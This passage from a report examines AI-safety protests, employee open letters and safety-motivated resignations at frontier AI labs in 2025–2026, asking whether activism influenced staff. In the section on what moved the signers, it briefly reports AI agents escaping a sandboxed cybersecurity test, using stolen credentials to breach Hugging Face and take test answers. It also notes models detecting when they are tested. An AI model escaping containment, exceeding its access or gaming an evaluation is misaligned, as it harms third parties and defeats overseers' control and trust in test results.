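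That last advantage also makes it easy for a company to offer wording instead of limits. OpenAI could add sentences and still keep the contract, and Google included a promise that nobody could enforce. The phrase "all lawful purposes" is also vaguer than it looks, because it gives ethics reviewers no particular weapon to object to. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. In that case, the reviewers knew what the technology was for.

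The deadline gave employees a reason to sign that week, which probably helps explain why Turner could collect about 250 signatures in a day or two. But it also hurried OpenAI's decision, and staff there learned of the deal too late to influence its original terms. At Google the pressure continued for two more months. By Turner's account, a Pentagon memo had given all the department's AI contractors until July 8 to accept such terms, but Google could sign at any time before then, and managers could keep saying there was nothing to worry about. Activists who want a lab to stop frontier development have even less to organize around, because the company rarely makes a visible decision to continue.

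Anthropic's refusal showed that a frontier lab could say no, which made it harder for other executives to claim they had no choice. It also gave dissatisfied users an alternative. No major lab has set a similar example for a pause by stopping development first. But employees who copied Anthropic's position inherited its limits. Turner's petition sought protection from surveillance only for Americans because the signers thought this would improve their chances, and he later regretted leaving out everyone else.

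The example became less persuasive as other companies signed. By late April, Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, and that the only lab to refuse had lost its government business. Turner thinks that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have brought OpenAI and Anthropic together. The joint letter had asked for almost exactly that in February, when Google had not yet signed and OpenAI was still negotiating.

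## Marches for a conditional pause and the employees' letter of July 2026

The employees who objected to military contracts made a request their companies could grant. PauseAI had done the same eight months earlier, when it pressed Google DeepMind over a missing safety report. In 2026, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race marched past the labs to ask for a conditional pause. On July 28, 17 days after the second San Francisco march, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter about slowing AI development.

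### The missing safety report

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had helped test them (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager."

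PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office on Monday, June 30. About 60 people came, though Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the turnout at "just a few dozen". Some staff who saw them looked bemused.

PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists three demands. Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set dates for publishing its safety reports, and name the government agencies and independent groups that tested each model. The first demand would close the loophole of releasing a model as a "preview," as Google initially did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

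PauseAI did not ask DeepMind's staff to do anything. It repeated that its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier development, but an engineer could support all three demands without wanting a moratorium. It was also easy to check whether the demands were met, for example by seeing whether a safety report appeared on time.

Google seems to have published a longer report in late June, too early for the protest on the 30th to have caused it, though the company may have known the protest was coming. PauseAI members then emailed their MPs, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. On August 29, a cross-party group of 60 lawmakers made much the same demands in a letter to Demis Hassabis, accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust." Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,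 had tested Gemini 2.5.

*One year of PauseAI UK* cites a TIME report that the institute did not get access to the model before its release. Google's answer could still be true if the institute tested the model afterward. A couple of months after the lawmakers' letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. This is the most concrete change that followed the campaign, but only the timing suggests a connection. In December, several of the MPs who had signed the letter spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. If outside pressure influenced Google, it probably came from legislators, because none of these accounts mentions a DeepMind employee who backed the demands.

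### A promise from every chief executive

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI UK held a march in London to ask AI labs to commit to a conditional pause, which none had yet done. It organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers, and Transformer estimated about 300 at the peak. They walked from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, past the offices of Meta and Google DeepMind.

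According to PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, the marchers wanted every AI chief executive to "publicly state their support for a pause in principle." They asked executives to support only a pause that every other company and country joined, under an international treaty, with independent auditors checking compliance. Hassabis's remark at Davos had encouraged the organizers, who thought his counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic "should only need a bit more pressure."

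Stop the AI Race wanted AI companies to commit to a conditional pause, not just support one in principle. The group marched in San Francisco on March 21, from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, and again on July 11, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In its invitation to the second march, Stop The AI Race argued that the labs' leaders had almost made the promise already. Dario Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race, and OpenAI's charter included a commitment to stop competing if another lab was closer to AGI. But their companies had kept building stronger models despite such statements, so another statement might not slow them down either.

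The demand was also ambiguous. The organizers asked each company to stop "if every other major AI company (and China) does the same," and "the same" could mean either stopping or promising to stop. A reader who replied to *You should come to The AI Protest* preferred the second meaning, under which a lab would stop once every other major lab had made the same promise. The last company to sign would then trigger the pause, so the labs could not all keep waiting for one another. But the promise would be harder to make, because an executive could no longer expect that nothing would happen.

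The press accounts of these marches do not report a reply from any of the companies.

### Whether lab staff joined

All three marches took place on Saturdays, which helped the organizers gather a crowd but meant that few employees would have been at their desks to see it. Unlike PauseAI's volunteers in 2023, the marchers were mainly addressing executives, reporters and the public.

The London marchers mostly had different concerns from the employees who were organizing at the time. Hundreds of workers at Google and OpenAI were signing the letter about military contracts that week. The marchers Transformer's reporter asked had not been following the dispute, though the reporter had expected to hear about it all day. Many marchers were worried about data centers, water or creative work, and one picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything."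 According to one participant, marchers chanted at "techbros" to get back in the basement. PauseAI UK's members later argued about whether the word was counterproductive.

Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) lists former AI lab employees among nearly 200 people at the March event in San Francisco, and Futurism mentions former tech workers and researchers. Neither report names them or explains when or why they left, so their presence does not show that a protest had persuaded anyone to quit. The size of the crowd is uncertain. Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) reported only "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began, but more people may have joined along the way.

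Before the July march, *You should come to The AI Protest* made the most direct appeal to current staff. It argued that marching would not be disloyal, because the companies had already "gestured at" stopping the race and an employee who marched would be supporting a goal the employer claimed to share. It also warned that if everyone stayed home to protect their own standing, nobody would say publicly what many believed privately.

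An employee who joins a march gives up a Saturday afternoon and takes some risk of being photographed, which is much less than quitting a job. The argument about loyalty is less convincing, since a manager may be unhappy to see an employee in a crowd shouting outside the company's building, whatever the company has published about pauses.

In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reported "hundreds," which is close to Sloan's estimate. Sloan does not mention meeting anyone from a lab. Some employees may have come without identifying themselves, since the appeal had told them they could attend "without being the story." If so, the public would not have known that insiders agreed with the marchers, which was the main reason for inviting them.

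The next two protests took place on weekdays and were much smaller. On Thursday, September 17, Trazzi invited employees to join a march to City Hall. Torrez counted about two dozen protesters (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026), so few employees can have taken part. The moment seemed favorable because Amodei had just endorsed slowing the race (Barmann, *Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026), but Trazzi had called the march at short notice, and it began at 9 a.m. on a working day. Some potential marchers may also have felt less need to protest once an executive seemed to agree with them.

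About two dozen people also rallied outside an OpenAI office on Tuesday, October 20, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The rally was part of a walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses, but the people walking out were activists who wanted Congress to freeze and regulate AI development. One sign made a demand that OpenAI researchers had little power to meet, "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions, organized the event, and an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke.

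### What the employees asked for

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is three short paragraphs long. The signers write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it, which is the danger of recursive self-improvement. They say society may need "the option to buy time," but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

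In their July 2026 letter, the employees do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They want the means to do so, which might include ways for one company to verify that another has stopped. Stop the AI Race had asked executives to promise a conditional pause first, leaving most of those means for later. Both groups started from the belief that no lab can safely stop by itself.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the employees' letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by August 2. The total was still above 1,300 in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about superintelligence.

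Many signers were very senior, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the chief executive, which takes far less courage than quitting or refusing work.

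Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, also reproduces a tally from the first evening of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 4% of the three companies' combined staff as listed on LinkedIn. Google's workers had supplied most of the early signatures on the February letter about military contracts, but Anthropic's supplied about half of those in this tally, so the two letters seem to have appealed to different people.

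Nobody has publicly explained how the letter came about, and its website does not name the organizers. Roon, a pseudonymous poster listed among OpenAI's signers, wrote of having signed under a real name, which "PTF people" replaced with the pseudonym because they thought it was cooler. PTF presumably stands for "Pacing the Frontier," so somebody was managing the list, but it isn't clear whether they worked at a lab.

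### What moved the signers

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names two victims, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems and take the test answers.

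Marchers had been asking for a pause since March. Sam Altman said that a security breach involving OpenAI's own software had forced the company to pause training, and that it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally." The pause came within days but didn't last. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released on August 28, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

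Some signers seem to have had the hacking in mind. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, wrote that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources than the labs had thought. Others wrote more about the speed of progress. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, he found the recent pace "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder to find.

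John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Many researchers may have held this view privately without knowing how many of their colleagues and competitors shared it. The May proposal for a pledge to stop work was meant to solve the same problem, but its signers would have had to give up months of work.

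### Whether the marches contributed

Neither the signers whom Mowshowitz quotes nor those whose comments appear first on the letter's website mention a protest. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race," which a protester could also have written. But people at the labs had been calling AI development a race for years, and Gao's comparison was with a nuclear chain reaction.

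Two people who had spoken at the March protest also discussed the letter, and neither credited the marches. When Fortune asked David Krueger, the founder of the nonprofit Evitable, why the employees had signed, he guessed at "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to." Those things could include the marches, but he went on to talk about misalignment and recursive self-improvement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, called the letter progress but thought it was "softpedaling." He assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording. Both men would have had reason to mention the marches if they thought the protests had helped.

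The 17-day gap is weak evidence that the marches prompted the letter. The organizers probably needed weeks to gather a thousand signatures from rival companies and agree on wording that OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse, so they may have started before July 11. The hacking may not have prompted the letter either, since it became public only a week before, but it may have persuaded people to sign what the organizers had already drafted.

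Anthropic's research on automated AI development is a more likely origin for the letter. The company published it in June, before both the hacking disclosure and the July march. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of the new code in the company's codebase, and argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace such acceleration. The letter uses almost the same phrase. Anthropic pointed out the connection when it endorsed the letter, and its staff were the largest group of signers. The March protest outside Anthropic's headquarters preceded the research and could have influenced it, but there is no evidence that it did.

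The companies whose employees signed the letter also do not match the ones the marchers visited. The March protesters went to xAI, which Mowshowitz calls "conspicuously missing" from the letter. Neither San Francisco march stopped at Meta, yet a substantial number of its employees signed. This is a crude test of the protests' effect, because the labs' cultures differ so much that those differences could easily hide it.

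One protest may be indirectly connected to the letter. Stephanie Chan, a Google research scientist who signed it, wrote in her comment that prominent AI leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. If she was thinking of Hassabis's remark at Davos, and if Trazzi's hunger strike and film led to that remark, then the protest helped give her an argument. There is little evidence for either assumption.

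Many signers also had reasons to keep their distance from the marchers. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and said "they don't want a pause." Viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised accelerationist followers to fight a permanent pause. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers were wise to write "pace," and that "stop" would have lost them a lot of signatures. Some of the letter's opponents tried to discredit it by linking it to campaigners against data centers, who had been part of the crowd in July.

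The letter's influence on the protesters is easier to show. When Trazzi called the September march, he noted that Amodei and Altman had both been advocating government intervention in "pacing the frontier," and he asked San Francisco to enforce "a full pacing" of model development. He adopted the employees' word "pacing" but used it to mean a pause, which, according to Wildeford, many of the employees did not want.

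## Resignations over safety and whether protest caused them

Six weeks after the employees' letter, on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his post had 169 million views by the following Sunday. His resignation is a natural case to examine for signs that protests have persuaded anyone to leave a frontier lab, because he explained his decision at length and gave several interviews.

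### Coxon's reasons

Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a safety researcher, but pretraining research mainly makes models more capable. Several researchers who had left with public warnings before him worked on safety, and their departures may have made their labs less careful. Activists who want to slow AI down have more to gain when someone like Coxon leaves.

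Coxon spent almost all of those three years at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, and critics who say he was there for six weeks. Coxon's own figures are at least consistent, since he said employees must stay for six months before any stock vests.

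He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He was answering a common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have made him a lot of money. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of recklessness too, which was unlikely to raise its share price.

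Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

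He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually "cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He finally left because of the pressure to race and because the models were becoming harder to monitor. He said they can often detect when someone is testing them and reason about it.

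The London hunger strikers described a DeepMind employee who stayed because the lab seemed more cautious than its rivals. Coxon had reasoned similarly when he switched to the lab he considered safer, but after four months he decided it wasn't good enough. A protester could also argue to the DeepMind employee that being safer than rivals isn't enough, but could not claim to have worked at such a lab.

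Coxon ended his thread by asking other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions." Nolan describes this as a call to follow his lead, but Coxon did not ask anyone to resign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that he urged researchers to think twice about what they were doing, which is closer to his words. People can call for different conditions without giving up their jobs, as the signers of the July letter had done.

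He also thought recent incidents had made "pacing agreements between US labs" more viable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Many signers of the July letter would have accepted pacing agreements, but a temporary ban is closer to what the marchers wanted.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are,"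 he added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

Hubinger and Marks hold the belief that many protesters are trying to spread, and they still work at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Someone who shares that view can think that today's work is fairly safe and that it is important to have careful people at the company later.

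In 2022, before the protests covered in this report, AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers about the risks of AI. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Not all respondents worked at frontier labs, but their answers suggest that researchers can believe AI poses such a risk and keep working in the field.

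Coxon and the colleagues who stayed seem to disagree mainly about how likely the labs are to slow down together. Coxon wrote that "speedrunning" alignment, or trying to solve it hurriedly during a race, could be justified only by extraordinary confidence that there was no better way. He thought there was a better way because he was optimistic about coordination. An engineer who believes that nobody will agree to slow down has a decent reason to stay and make the race a little safer. A protester may therefore be more likely to persuade that engineer to quit by arguing that an agreement is achievable than by arguing that AI is dangerous.

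The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. For anyone studying why people leave, though, the estimate's accuracy matters less than the fact that someone who holds it has decided to stay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon too. On September 12 he published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo thinks this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing," because Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training. Coxon, however, told ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted.

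Coxon's resignation may not have prompted the essay that appeared four days later, because executives were already moving toward a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said before the resignation that he favored voluntary steps to slow down, and Amodei had signed the July letter.

### Why his warning spread

Earlier resignations had drawn much less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's farewell to OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's to Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to replies from Hubinger and the other insiders, which made one man's claim closer to an admission by the company's own staff.

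Lichtenberg gives more weight to the public's mood. Polls showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter. He also warns that people copy one another online, so the size of a warning's audience is not evidence of whether it is true.

The two explanations are compatible. If Lichtenberg's is even partly right, people campaigning about electricity bills may have helped Coxon find an audience for a warning about extinction. They would then have influenced how the public received his resignation, but that would not show that anyone outside the company influenced his decision to resign.

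### Whether protesters influenced him

Coxon's thread doesn't mention protesters. Neither do the reports of his interviews with Axios and ABC News, or the reasons that Common Dreams quotes from The Wall Street Journal. He did single out the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he called a warning shot.

He also told ABC News that conversations about the big risks had become more frequent in recent months, and that staff in any part of the company would have one "around a couple of times a week." Employees could therefore learn about the risks from colleagues without any protest.

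Coxon probably had more chances than most people to meet a protester. Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors while he worked there, and activists marched to Anthropic in July 2026, about two months after he joined, by his account. The coverage doesn't make clear where he worked, but OpenAI's San Francisco staff would have found the protests hard to miss, especially during the November 2025 lockdown. His silence about the protests suggests that they didn't weigh heavily with him, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who wants senators to take him seriously might prefer not to mention protesters in costume.

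The evidence that Coxon had outside help concerns publicity. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. But giving a national newspaper an exclusive interview before posting is unusual for someone who, as Coxon told ABC News, "wasn't actually hoping for any big response."

Later that month the technology news outlet Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any third party. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the claim, which relies on unnamed sources. One of them said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

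Soares had spoken at the March protest in San Francisco, so the report suggests a connection, through a publicist, between Coxon and people who support protests. Even if every detail is correct, the report shows only that Coxon had help announcing his decision, not how he reached it. None of this coverage describes him marching or working with a protest group after he left. The Next Web reports only that he was leaving the industry.

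His resignation is therefore the middle grade of evidence, like Caitlin Kalinowski's from OpenAI.

### What others said when they left

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Like Coxon, he was prepared to lose money. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he believed refusing would cost him equity that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped those terms.

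Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety team, followed in May. The American Bazaar quotes a post in which he said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities." He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He then went to work on safety at Anthropic. A protester who wanted him to do safety research where managers supported it might count that as a success, but it would be a failure for one who wanted him to stop working for frontier labs.

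OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned that same week. Lichtenberg includes him among the safety-motivated departures because he left amid disputes about how much to prioritize safety. But his public farewell gave no sign of a dispute. In it, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left the previous November. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Sharma, who planned to study poetry, gave broader reasons for leaving Anthropic. He described peril from a series of connected crises, not only AI, and wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

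Two more departures from OpenAI had little to do with catastrophic risk. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left in September 2025, reportedly told colleagues that the company had grown reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Zoë Hitzig, another researcher, wrote in The New York Times in February 2026 that she had deep reservations about OpenAI's advertising plans. She feared that companies could use what people had told chatbots about their health and beliefs to manipulate them.

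None of these people mentioned a protest in their stated reasons for leaving. Most of the reasons concerned things that protesters outside couldn't have seen, such as how computing power was divided, a dispute with managers or an unpublished paper. The people who left over military contracts, including Alexander Turner at Google, also cited developments inside their companies or in the wider news.

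Many safety resignations may have a more mundane explanation. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside*, a 2025 forum post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, wrote that most people who left safety jobs at the labs found the work unpleasant or expected to do better research elsewhere. This is only one person's impression, and it fits Leike, who left a team short of computing power for a competitor, much better than it fits Coxon, who left the industry.

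If the commenter is right, a departing employee's public warning may be sincere but describe only part of the reason for leaving. That would also slightly support Michaël Trazzi's advice to protesters to keep coming back and be annoying, since someone who is already tired of the job might be more affected by an unpleasant walk to the office than by an argument about extinction. But no one in these accounts reports leaving because protesters were annoying, and it would be strange if the employees who worry most about safety did.

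### Why timing proves little

A lab that employs 3,000 people and loses 10% of them a year would lose about 25 a month without any protest. These numbers are illustrative, and the real rate could easily be half or twice as high, which would mean roughly 12 or 50 departures a month. At any of these rates, several people will leave in the week after almost any protest.

If a protest persuaded three people to quit in a month when 25 would otherwise have left, the total would rise to 28. But if employees decide independently, chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about five in either direction, which is the square root of 25. Nobody could detect the extra three from the total, even with the company's personnel records. The protest would have to persuade ten or more people to quit before the month looked unusual. The real variation is probably larger, because people often wait to quit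 until they receive a bonus or their shares vest.

Looking only at worried employees doesn't solve the problem. By early August 2026, 1,324 people had signed the letter about pacing AI development. If they also leave at a rate of 10% a year, about 11 would leave each month. Each could seem to have been persuaded to quit, having recently signed a public statement of concern, even if they left because of a new baby or a better offer.

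The protests have also become so frequent that a researcher who resigns for unrelated reasons could easily seem to be responding to one. In the first ten months of 2026, activists protested at lab offices or marched past them on at least six days: February 28, March 3, March 21, July 11, September 17 and October 20. Nearly four in ten days in that period fell on one of those dates or within the following four weeks.

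Coxon resigned 59 days after the July march and nine days before the September one. If Trazzi had called the September march two weeks earlier, Coxon would have quit five days after it. It would have been tempting to credit the marchers, even though his reasons would have been the same.

Kokotajlo and Leike left OpenAI about two and three months after the February 2024 picket, where protesters had pleaded with the company's engineers to quit. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman only three months before the picket, and that was a much more important event for people who doubted the company's leadership, though the dates could also fit delayed persuasion by the protesters. Adler announced his departure in January 2025 but had left two months earlier, so the announcement is the wrong date to compare with that winter's protests.

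Timing would be more useful evidence if several people left the same team within days of a protest aimed at their work, while a similar team elsewhere lost nobody. A researcher would still want to ask those who left why they did.

### Departures nobody hears about

People who resign publicly are a small and unusual sample. They are willing to argue with a former employer, and they tend to have reasons that sound good in writing. An engineer who left after talking with a picketer might tell her manager only that it was time for a change. A legal agreement could discourage her from saying more, as OpenAI's agreements did until 2024. She might also cite a worry about unreliable models because she thinks it would impress her colleagues more than the conversation with the picketer.

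Declined job offers leave even less evidence. A candidate who sees a hunger striker on the way to an interview may later turn the job down because of it. The company loses a researcher, but there is no resignation to report, and the striker never finds out. If labs are short of people who can train frontier models, a few such refusals could matter as much as a famous departure. Outsiders also see no change when an employee asks to move from pretraining to safety work.

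A protest could also influence someone too gradually for them to notice. Someone might walk past a protest in March, mention it to a friend in May, and resign in the fall because of the race between the labs. She would truthfully give the race as her reason, though the protest might have started the conversation. But a novel or a news story could just as easily have started it, so this possibility doesn't entitle the protesters to any credit.

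There is some reason to doubt that many people have left mainly because of a protest. Activists would have been eager to introduce such a person to the press, and the response to Coxon showed that a departing researcher could reach a large audience. People who quit because of a protest and wanted to say so publicly therefore seem rare, but this reasoning applies much less to people who left quietly or never joined. The labs could learn more by asking about protests in exit interviews and when candidates turn them down, though they would have little reason to publish the answers.

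## Anthropic's stock market debut and a second hunger strike, November 2026

KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon was among more than 100 people at a protest there on Thursday, November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. He had resigned from Anthropic ten weeks earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave a speech. Both men had quit before they protested, whereas protesters who appeal to employees hope the protest will lead them to quit.

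The rally, called Ban RSI, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, writes that the organizers had planned it only a couple of days in advance. La Vie Zine's *Anthropic’s IPO day marked by celebration, caution, and protests* (2026) reported roughly 120 people there at about 11 a.m., though, some of whom had come from Berkeley on a charter bus. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, described them as AI researchers and community members. The researchers did not necessarily work at AI labs, since David Krueger, one of the speakers, is a professor.

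Some of the protesters' arguments came from Anthropic itself. Pho reports that the company warned in its listing paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." In a November filing, Anthropic said its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). The company says it has not achieved recursive self-improvement and doesn't know when it will arrive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026) quotes protesters who weren't reassured. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said governments should intervene when companies admit that AI could endanger lives.

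### The sit-in

At the start of the day, an organizer tried to keep the protest legal by taping a line along the sidewalk where Anthropic's property began, and the building's security guards thanked him. Later, five people started a sit-in at the front doors. They included Guido Reichstadter, Cynthia Papermaster of the antiwar group Code Pink, and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had begun a jail sentence in August for blocking OpenAI's doors.

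By 2:30 p.m. police had handcuffed at least four protesters, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. Officers formed a wall around the front door, so an employee who wanted to talk to a protester would have had to walk past them. Most of the crowd had already left.

Unlike Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI in February 2025, the sit-in took place on a working day. But *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and other executives were in New York for the opening bell. The sit-in could therefore inconvenience Anthropic's staff and neighbors, but not its chief executive.

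A separate protest in New York had little to do with employees. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to Nasdaq's building in Times Square. The organizers feared that pension funds would lose money when the AI bubble burst, and some protesters objected to Anthropic's military work.

### Messages to the people inside

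Some of the signs in San Francisco seemed to be meant for Anthropic's staff. One read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier." Another read "What did METR see?", a reference to a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most passersby would not understand a third, "hold swarm help peer ban RSI." None of these was a call to resign. That day, a passing construction worker shouted "Get a fucking job!" at the protesters.

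Tadepalli thought the protest was much too friendly to Anthropic. When one speaker ended with "shut it down!", the crowd cheered, and the speaker hurried back to the microphone to explain that this meant shutting down recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli argued that such a protest would look like "a family squabble" to a reporter. He cited Michel Justen's reporting on the event, in which a man named Hu found it difficult to protest against Anthropic's employees because "we actually like these people."

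Tadepalli also considered whether a harsher message would alienate employees who care about safety, and decided it wouldn't. In 2022 he had helped organize a graduate student strike at the University of California. Many of the students liked their advisors and worried about offending them, but the organizers did not soften their demands, and the professors he spoke to understood that the strike wasn't personal.

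The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. The graduate students wanted better treatment from the university, and a professor could support them and keep doing the same research. Ban RSI wanted to outlaw work that some Anthropic employees were doing. An engineer may take that demand personally, however politely a protester puts it.

According to Davis, many prominent accelerationists (people who want AI to advance faster) and other figures in AI published a statement that month, after Anthropic's filing about recursive self-improvement, accusing the company of being disingenuous about AI safety.

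This charge could trouble an employee who had joined because she thought the most careful company should be in the lead. But the accelerationists' signatures made the statement easier to dismiss. An employee could reasonably suspect that people who want faster AI had signed to hurt a competitor or discredit safety rules.

### What the listing did to the cost of quitting

The listing also gave employees' stock a public price. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes.

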